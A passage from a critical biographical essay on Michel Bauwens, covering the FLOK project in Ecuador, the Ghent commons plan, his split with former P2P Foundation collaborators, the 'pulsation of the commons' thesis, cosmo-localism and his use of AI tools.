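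Bauwens's account of government support and the organisers' account can both be true. Bauwens says that he never met either sponsoring minister, René Ramírez or Guillaume Long, because more than a dozen meetings were planned and all were cancelled. He adds that the minister of knowledge forbade his staff to attend the summit and changed his mind only the day before it began. The organisers record that Long, who held that post, opened the summit, but a minister may give an opening speech for a project to which he has given little time.

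Bauwens also reports that Correa did not know FLOK existed, citing someone in the president's communications department and other witnesses. But Correa did know about the policy FLOK was meant to serve. Guevara Barreto's interviewees say that Ramírez presented a draft law on the knowledge economy to Correa on 28 November 2013, and two days later Correa explained it to the public on his weekly programme. If Bauwens's witnesses are right, the government was pursuing a knowledge economy at the highest level and FLOK was a side project.

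He mainly concluded that reformers must give up the romantic idea that they can "hack a country", because a country and its people are not a computer program. Before the summit, he had told Poynder that the people who hired him believed in hacking a country. In future he wanted plans to grow from existing local support and to begin with cities and regions. The organisers came close to agreeing, writing that a country allows innovation but is never a field for experiments, and that nearly everyone they spoke to liked the goal and asked how to reach it "here and now". Vila Viñas thought Ecuadorian civil society had been the hardest group to mobilise, partly because of the project's foreign staff and language and partly because people identified the project with the state.

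Bauwens did not consider the project a failure. He credited the government with funding research that no other country would have paid for and never interfering in its content. In Sigchos, he met a mayor and a local assembly eager to start. He had told Poynder that he would consider the project a relative success if the government acted on even 20 per cent of the proposals.

### The missing chapter

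The quarrel became public in June 2015, when the organisers published FLOK's results as a book without Bauwens's framework. On the mailing list, he called the book a "censored version" that left out the main strategic document. He wrote that removing his name would be in the tradition of Stalinism, then accused the editors of removing it from the list of authors. He also accused the people behind the book of using threats and "offers of corruption" to prevent an independent evaluation.

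On 18 June the editors replied in *Response to the accusations made by Michel Bauwens* (Barandiaran and Vila-Viñas, 2015) that he was not listed as an author because he had no chapter in the book. They said they had rejected his manuscript for its quality, citing quotations of up to two pages, missing references and repeated paragraphs. They also said they could not afford a lawsuit over the text, much of which overlapped with *Network Society and Future Scenarios*, his book with Kostakis, which Palgrave Macmillan had published under a restrictive copyright. They pointed out that his name appeared 27 times in their book, which also credited him as research director.

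The 27 mentions refute the charge that they erased Bauwens. The copyright problem was also real, and awkward for an advocate of the commons. Their view of the manuscript's quality is harder to assess because they were judging an opponent's work. Their reply does not address the alleged threats or offers of corruption. Bauwens's collaborator Stacco Troncoso edited a separate version of the plan, which appeared on a new site, Commons Transition.

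### Ecuador's knowledge code

In 2016 Ecuador passed a law on the "social economy of knowledge, creativity and innovation", usually called the Código Ingenios. It replaced the 1998 intellectual property law and aimed to widen access to knowledge within the limits of international treaties. FLOK had hoped to influence this reform, and in 2015 Vila Viñas wrote that much of the project's content was in the draft then before the National Assembly.

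FLOK's share in the law appears small. Guevara Barreto, who drew on ten interviews with people involved and the assembly's archives for a master's thesis, dates the start of the work to Ramírez's appointment as head of SENESCYT in November 2011. SENESCYT hired a law firm in 2012, but was dissatisfied with the results and formed its own drafting team. The main ideas were therefore in place before Bauwens's researchers began. In February 2014 SENESCYT put the draft on a wiki, which had received about 40,000 entries by 2016, many of them unusable. One interviewee remembered FLOK, "a group of people from Spain", among the contributors.

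Accounts of the wiki's origin also differ. Barandiaran and colleagues describe it as a transfer of FLOK's methods, while several of Guevara Barreto's interviewees credit Ramírez with the idea, and one says a Brazilian internet law inspired it. Later changes make any influence from FLOK even harder to trace. A team at the knowledge ministry helped write the articles on free software in 2015, the production ministry raised objections during trade talks with the European Union, and the creative industries lobbied the assembly. FLOK contributed to the consultation, but there is no good evidence that it changed any particular article of the final law.

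The FLOK project's clearest practical result was an online training platform for public employees. The institute launched it from a FLOK design, and it was already offering courses when Vila Viñas evaluated the project. He called the project's overall impact "ambivalent" and blamed the weak follow-up partly on staffing, which had fallen to a tenth of its former level after June 2014.

### Ghent

Bauwens was able to follow his own advice about cities in 2017, when Ghent in Belgium commissioned and paid for a plan. He worked there for three months with Yurek Onzia as coordinator. Conditions were far better than in Quito. Ghent had supported citizens' initiatives for years, and *Commons Transition Plan for the City of Ghent* (Bauwens and Onzia, 2017) thanks the mayor, his chief of staff and the councillors for their involvement. The city also asked a narrower question: how it should respond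 to the commons its residents were already creating.

The research began with those residents. REFLOW's *Ghent*, an entry in a European project's collection of city policies, lists a map of 500 initiatives, 80 interviews, 70 questionnaires and nine workshops on subjects such as food and transport. The resulting proposals included a City Lab as part of a clear structure for cooperation between the city and citizens' groups, according to the Green European Foundation (2019). The Green European Journal notes, however, that Belgian cities have limited room to set their own policies and taxes, and Ghent could not have rewritten copyright law as Ecuador did.

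The best-known commons project to follow the plan was Saint Joseph's church in the Rabot district, which the city bought in 2019 to run together with residents. *Bringing the commons to life*, published by URBACT, the European Union's exchange programme for cities, describes an open call for a project coordinator and a property agreement between the coordinator and the city. This looks like a partner state in practice, but the plan was not the project's only source. Ghent had let citizens use empty sites and buildings for over a decade, with a €300,000 fund for such projects. URBACT's *Sharing principles and legal tools to enable participation* (2021) connects the purchase with an earlier project on temporary use and with an exchange in which Ghent studied how Naples manages urban commons.

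The city's later policy more closely resembles Bauwens's proposals. In his 2015 summary he had called for local "assemblies of the commons" to bring together the people who create and maintain commons. *Samen stad maken begint in de wijken* (De Bruycker, 2021) is the city's policy note on participation and neighbourhood work. In it De Bruycker, the alderwoman responsible, reports that Ghent had gained a platform for the commons in recent years, and that it had since widened to include neighbourhood initiatives and citizens' collectives. The city consulted the platform on the note and held evenings with commons groups to prepare a joint action plan. De Bruycker also listed "room for the commons" among the city's planned actions.

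## Current writing and roles

Bauwens now works mainly as a writer and editor. His newsletter, *Fourth Generation Civilization*, comes out about once a week, with twelve posts between 5 August and 30 October 2026. He labelled six as guest articles, and several others introduce or reprint someone else's work. He did much the same on the foundation's early blog, where he found material about the commons and shared it with a comment.

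The fullest list of his other roles is in an undated profile by the Centre Leo Apostel, a research centre at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. According to the profile, he directs the P2P Foundation, studies "civilizational transition" for the Civilization Research Institute and coordinates research for the Global Chinese Commons, a "crypto-nomadic community". The profile describes his work for SMart, a European cooperative for independent workers, as finished. He advised SMart on welfare reform from 2018 to 2022, so the profile dates from 2022 or later. Bauwens's posts from 2026 show that he still works with the foundation's wiki, but the profile is the only evidence for his role at the institute.

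### The break with former collaborators

Many of the people who built the foundation with Bauwens no longer work with him. The quarrel began in the Facebook groups he ran, over Jordan Peterson, a Canadian psychologist and prominent critic of postmodernism and feminism. In *Details on the Cancellation of Michel Bauwens*, which he wrote in March 2019 and later prefaced, Bauwens (2022) says he posted two critical videos to warn his followers about Peterson's ideas. He dates the posts to August 2017 in one place and August 2018 in another. The later date fits better, because a copy of P2P-Left's *p2p left* (2018) dates from September 2018. It is the self-description of a separate group explicitly committed to intersectionality, the idea that disadvantages such as those of race, sex and class combine.

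Bauwens has not always described the posts as a warning. In *Cancel Culture*, Postle (2021) quotes him as saying that he shared two texts by Peterson that he found interesting but did not agree with.

Bauwens argues that commons need people who disagree about politics to work together. In his view, a free-software project can't turn away good programmers for how they vote, and transhumanists, conservative Christians and others had coexisted peacefully on his forums for ten years. He says he supports the civil rights, women's and gay rights movements but rejects "identitarian" politics, in which group identity is both the means and the end. He also says that people told him his skin colour disqualified him from some subjects, and that they treated even criticism of Peterson as support.

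Kevin Carson, an American anarchist whose work Bauwens had promoted, broke with the foundation in August 2019. He wrote on *STIGMERGY*, the blog of the Center for a Stateless Society, that the Facebook group was full of attacks on "identity politics" and that people who objected had faced bans and harassment. In *Response to Kevin Carson's Statement of Disassociation*, Bauwens called this hearsay. Carson had relied on other people's reports because he did not use Facebook. But Bauwens himself confirmed that a few dozen members left in anger and that the forum expelled half a dozen, he said for personal attacks. He also told Carson that the forums were personal projects, although in the account Postle quotes he calls them "P2P Foundation platforms".

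The letter of dissociation followed in March 2021. Its opening, which colak (2021) quotes in the software forum thread *p2p foundation*, calls the foundation "the dominion of a single man". The letter says that Bauwens had turned the Facebook pages and the wiki into what many signatories saw as a pulpit for reactionary politics, and that women, people of colour and LGBT members felt "unheard, demeaned, disparaged and unsafe". The forum post names the author as Dmytri Kleiner, whose licence had been Bauwens's model in Ecuador. The letter has also been attributed to Zvi Baranoff.

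Critics also accused Bauwens of racial colour-blindness, or treating everyone alike and so leaving existing disadvantages in place. He replies that people should not judge one another by biological markers, and points to equal numbers of women and men at his events and about 100 interviews with women in the movement. Yet he acknowledges that his forum had more men and more contributions from men. Equal rules alone would not change that. A forum can also become less diverse in its views without banning anyone, if members leave because of what they read there.

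Postle, a therapist and longtime colleague of Bauwens, read the whole letter and its long appendix of emails. He found some impatience with criticism but no abuse from Bauwens, and thought much of the disputed material was of "notably dubious quality". He firmly supports Bauwens, so his low opinion of the material deserves more weight than his finding of no abuse. He also reports that a third of the allies who used to invite Bauwens to speak stopped, and that his income crashed. Postle doesn't date these losses, and by March 2021 the pandemic had stopped most conference travel anyway.

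In Bauwens's theory, people who dislike how a project is run can fork it, as P2P-Left roughly did. But a discussion group has little to copy except its members and its name, so the right to leave is a weaker check on a moderator than on the head of a software project.

The wiki then became part of the dispute. In "Think (not) like a commoner", published on 30 May 2021, Alex Pazaitis, who wrote *The Commons Manifesto* with Bauwens and Kostakis, alleged that Bauwens had removed several signatories from the wiki. Two weeks after the removals, Bauwens allegedly edited the entry on the P2P Lab, to which several signatories belonged, to play down its role. Other editors reportedly restored the entries. If Bauwens did make these edits, they are hard to reconcile with the pluralism he had defended against Carson.

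By that November he was applying his criticism to whole governments. In *Michel Bauwens on the Woke State as a Roadblock for the Commons*, Bauwens (2021) argued that English-speaking countries were moving from equal citizenship towards sharing out resources by group. He thought this was driving working-class voters away from red-green coalitions, historically the best partners for commons policies, and towards right-wing populists who mostly cared little for redistribution or ecology. He found it hard to see any outcome other than civil war. He cited only a handful of programmes, including Covid relief under President Biden and vaccine priorities in Vermont, and gave no voting figures to show that such policies, rather than something else, caused the left to lose support.

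### The pulsation of the commons

Bauwens's reasons for expecting a revival of the commons come from history more than from party politics. Bauwens and Ramos, in *Placing the Commons in a Temporal Framework*, call the pattern they see the "pulsation of the commons". Jose Ramos works at the University of the Sunshine Coast in Australia. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Tribes, kingdoms, empires and nation-states compete with their neighbours. To keep up, they take more from their land and frontiers than nature can replace.
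2. Resources run down, and the society declines.
3. Local producers, often alongside religious reformers, pool land, tools and knowledge, which lets them live on less.
4. The land recovers and yields a surplus.
5. The surplus makes expansion attractive again, and the commons weaken.

Bauwens and Ramos picture this as a spiral, because societies also grow more complex with each turn. They see a shorter version under capitalism, in waves of 50 to 60 years, though economists dispute whether these waves exist. Farmers who lost their common land became factory workers and set up mutual insurance against illness and poverty. Governments later took over these schemes and turned them into the welfare state.

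Their main example is the end of the western Roman Empire. As it broke up, monks pooled their knowledge and shared buildings and workshops, so they lived on far less than the Roman elite had. Production moved back to the countryside, to feudal manors. From about 970 the Peace of God movement united monks and peasants, and several hundred towns and regions signed charters that reduced fighting. Farms became more productive, people returned to the towns, and craftsmen formed guilds. Over the next three centuries the population of western Europe tripled.

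Bauwens had told Cook a different version in 2010, in which a clever slave owner frees his slaves, lets them farm for themselves and takes half the harvest. The owner then needs 100 soldiers to control them instead of 1,000. Bauwens described the Church as an "open global design community" because travelling monks spread new techniques across Europe without copyright to stop them. He thought the internet now did the same for people returning to local production.

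In the 2010 version, Rome is a single precedent, and slave owners protecting their own interests take much of the initiative. In the paper, Rome is one turn of a recurring cycle, and monks and peasants lead the recovery. The 2010 version describes the manor better. Villagers did manage some fields in common, but a serf who owed half his crop to a lord lived under what Fiske, whose scheme Bauwens and Ramos use, calls authority ranking.

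The thesis is difficult to test because it so far rules out very little. Thriving monasteries, a crushed movement and state conservation all count as confirmation. The crushed movement was the Mohists in China, craftsmen who allied with discontented farmers and called for universal love and public welfare. The authorities suppressed them, and a later empire adopted some of their demands. The example of state conservation is Japan after 1600, where, according to Bauwens and Ramos, the emperor protected a largely deforested country as "imperial commons". But the Tokugawa shoguns ruled Japan in that period, and land that a ruler protects by decree is not a commons in the sense of a resource its users govern.

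The timing is just as loose. The Peace of God came five centuries after the fall of Rome, and with no limit on the delay, any revival can count as a response to some earlier crisis. The guilds also fit the pattern poorly, because they spread during an expansion, when commons should be weakening. Bauwens and Ramos reply that the commons helped create the prosperity. That may be true, but it means commons can grow in both halves of the cycle.

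Most of the cases come from Mark Whitaker, whose book *Ecological Revolution* covers 3,000 years in China, Japan and Europe. Whitaker argues that environmental decline regularly provokes religious movements against the state. Bauwens and Ramos call this work well suited to testing their hypothesis, but the examples that support the hypothesis also come from it. Bauwens still relies on Whitaker and introduced Whitaker's next book to newsletter readers on 18 October 2026.

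Other evidence covers only part of the argument. Bauwens and Ramos say that competing class societies "always" overuse their resources, citing a model called HANDY by Motesharrei, Rivas and Kalnay. Their own footnote describes it as a "thought-experiment model" with four variables, which can show how a society might collapse but not that every society did. Peter Turchin's research on long cycles in farming societies is better evidence for the decline because it uses historical records. Bauwens and Ramos add the idea that commons then help societies recover, and they know of no similar studies of capitalism.

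To test the theory fairly, researchers would need a list of resource crises from someone with no stake in it. They would decide beforehand how to measure commons and how soon a revival must come, then count the crises that produced no revival. For the present revival, Bauwens and Ramos cite a count from Ghent, where the number of urban commons rose from 50 to nearly 500 in ten years. Elsewhere in the paper, they present this as tenfold growth in urban commons generally.

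Even if the cycle is real, it does not support the conclusion drawn from it. Earlier societies could move to new land, but today's overuse is worldwide, so Bauwens and Ramos conclude that humanity must "abandon the cycle altogether" and keep its resource use steady. Yet in the cycle they describe, each revival ends in renewed expansion. Tokugawa Japan comes closest to an exception, with a stable population until 1868, but rapid industrialisation followed.

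Bauwens and Ramos propose "magisteria of the commons", international institutions that would track vital resources, limit their use and work out fair shares. Bauwens argues in a 2026 post, *The historical evolution of translocal civilizational infrastructures*, that markets became global and states partly so, while commons stayed mostly local and have nobody to represent them globally. He and Ramos expect countries to join the magisteria to avoid wars over scarce resources, as European countries joined the European Union after the Second World War. But those countries had already been through the war that convinced them, while the magisteria would have to persuade governments before a war started.

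### Cosmo-localism and Chinese industry

For the economy, Bauwens and Ramos propose cosmo-localism, which means sharing knowledge and designs worldwide while making physical goods as locally as possible. Their example is the multifactory, a type of shared craft workshop. About 120 of these workshops across Europe exchange designs and know-how through a common pool called the Invisible Factory.

Suppose a welder in one multifactory designs a cargo trailer for bicycles and adds the drawings to the pool. A workshop in another country downloads them, changes the frame to suit the steel it can buy, and builds ten trailers for local customers, so only the file crosses a border. When one of the trailers cracks at a joint, the workshop strengthens the joint and adds the correction to the pool, which gives the next builder a better design.

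A factory could probably make the trailer with less labour. Bauwens and Ramos answer that transport consumes three times as many resources as production, so avoiding it would make up for a good deal of inefficiency, but they give no source for the figure. They also expect savings from using the best knowledge available anywhere for each local job.

The rule about weight doesn't help much if the customers want an electric motor and a battery. Both are light enough to post, but a craft workshop can't make battery cells from a drawing. Bauwens and Nahrada (2026) discuss this kind of dependence in *How should Bioregionalism adapt to 'China outside China' ?*. Franz Nahrada works on cooperation between bioregions around the Danube. A bioregion is an area with natural boundaries, such as a river basin, instead of political ones.

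The article starts from an essay by the futurist Chor Pharn. Chinese companies are moving factories to countries such as Vietnam and Mexico, but the machinery, components, software and engineering behind them often remain tied to China. Pharn therefore cares less about where a factory is or who owns it than about who can build the next one. A host country escapes dependence when its engineers can modify the technology, its suppliers can survive on their own, its institutions can govern the system, and it can eventually produce the next generation of the technology itself.

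By this standard, the trailer workshop is independent for frames but relies on others for batteries. Publishing the battery's design would help engineers modify it, but would not give them the machinery, suppliers or years of practice needed to produce it. This is a problem for Bauwens's hope that small workshops could compete with multinationals by sharing what they learn, because sharing an innovation is much easier than sharing the ability to manufacture it.

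The article advises bioregions to adapt the productive capacity of planetary industry to local needs rather than aim for self-sufficiency or try to defeat that industry. It also warns that they could become the "ecological management layer" of somebody else's industrial system. This is a considerable change from 2010, when Bauwens called extensive globalisation "essentially dead", though he said it might last another 30 years.

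### Artificial intelligence

An AI wrote most of the article on China. Nahrada asked it to write from Bauwens's point of view, and Bauwens published the result with minor changes and a preface. In the preface he says that he uses AI nearly every day for research but generally not for writing, because he does not want to lose his skill in thinking and writing. He made an exception because Nahrada had done the prompting and he agreed with the result. The article is therefore good evidence of what Bauwens endorses, but not of how he would have argued it.

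For research, Bauwens uses DeepSeek and ChatGPT with Zeon, a tool that directs chatbots to a limited body of knowledge, and tells them to answer "according to the P2P Wiki". He says this gives him specialised answers with very little "slop", and that the chatbots seem to know how he thinks, which is unsurprising because he compiled much of the wiki himself. Zeon is therefore useful for searching a very large archive, but poor for finding objections he has not already collected.

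In his 2026 post on translocal institutions, Bauwens gives AI a much larger role, in what he calls a speculative proposal. AI would combine knowledge that has become too vast for any person or institution to survey, and make ecological processes, such as changes in soil or the flow of materials, visible to people making decisions about them. He writes that AI would not speak for nature or replace human judgement, and that governing would not be its main function. He doesn't say who would own the models or check their summaries. His own theory of netarchical capitalism makes ownership an obvious question, since a company that supplied everyone's information about the world would have more power than one that hosts their photographs.

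On 30 October 2026 Bauwens published a more critical view by a guest, the French philosopher Alexandre Monnin. *From the Commons to Negative Commons* (Monnin, 2026) comes from an interview whose French title describes generative AI as relying on a commons it is degrading. Monnin studies "negative commons", harmful infrastructures that people depend on and cannot simply remove. Bauwens doubts that "commons" is the right word for something no community governs. He also objects to Monnin's reading of *Sauver le monde* as a promise that commons will solve everything, and says he only ever considered them a necessary ingredient. Monnin's complaint about free software is close to Bauwens's own argument for the reciprocity licence, that openness alone does not make those who benefit from a commons help maintain it.
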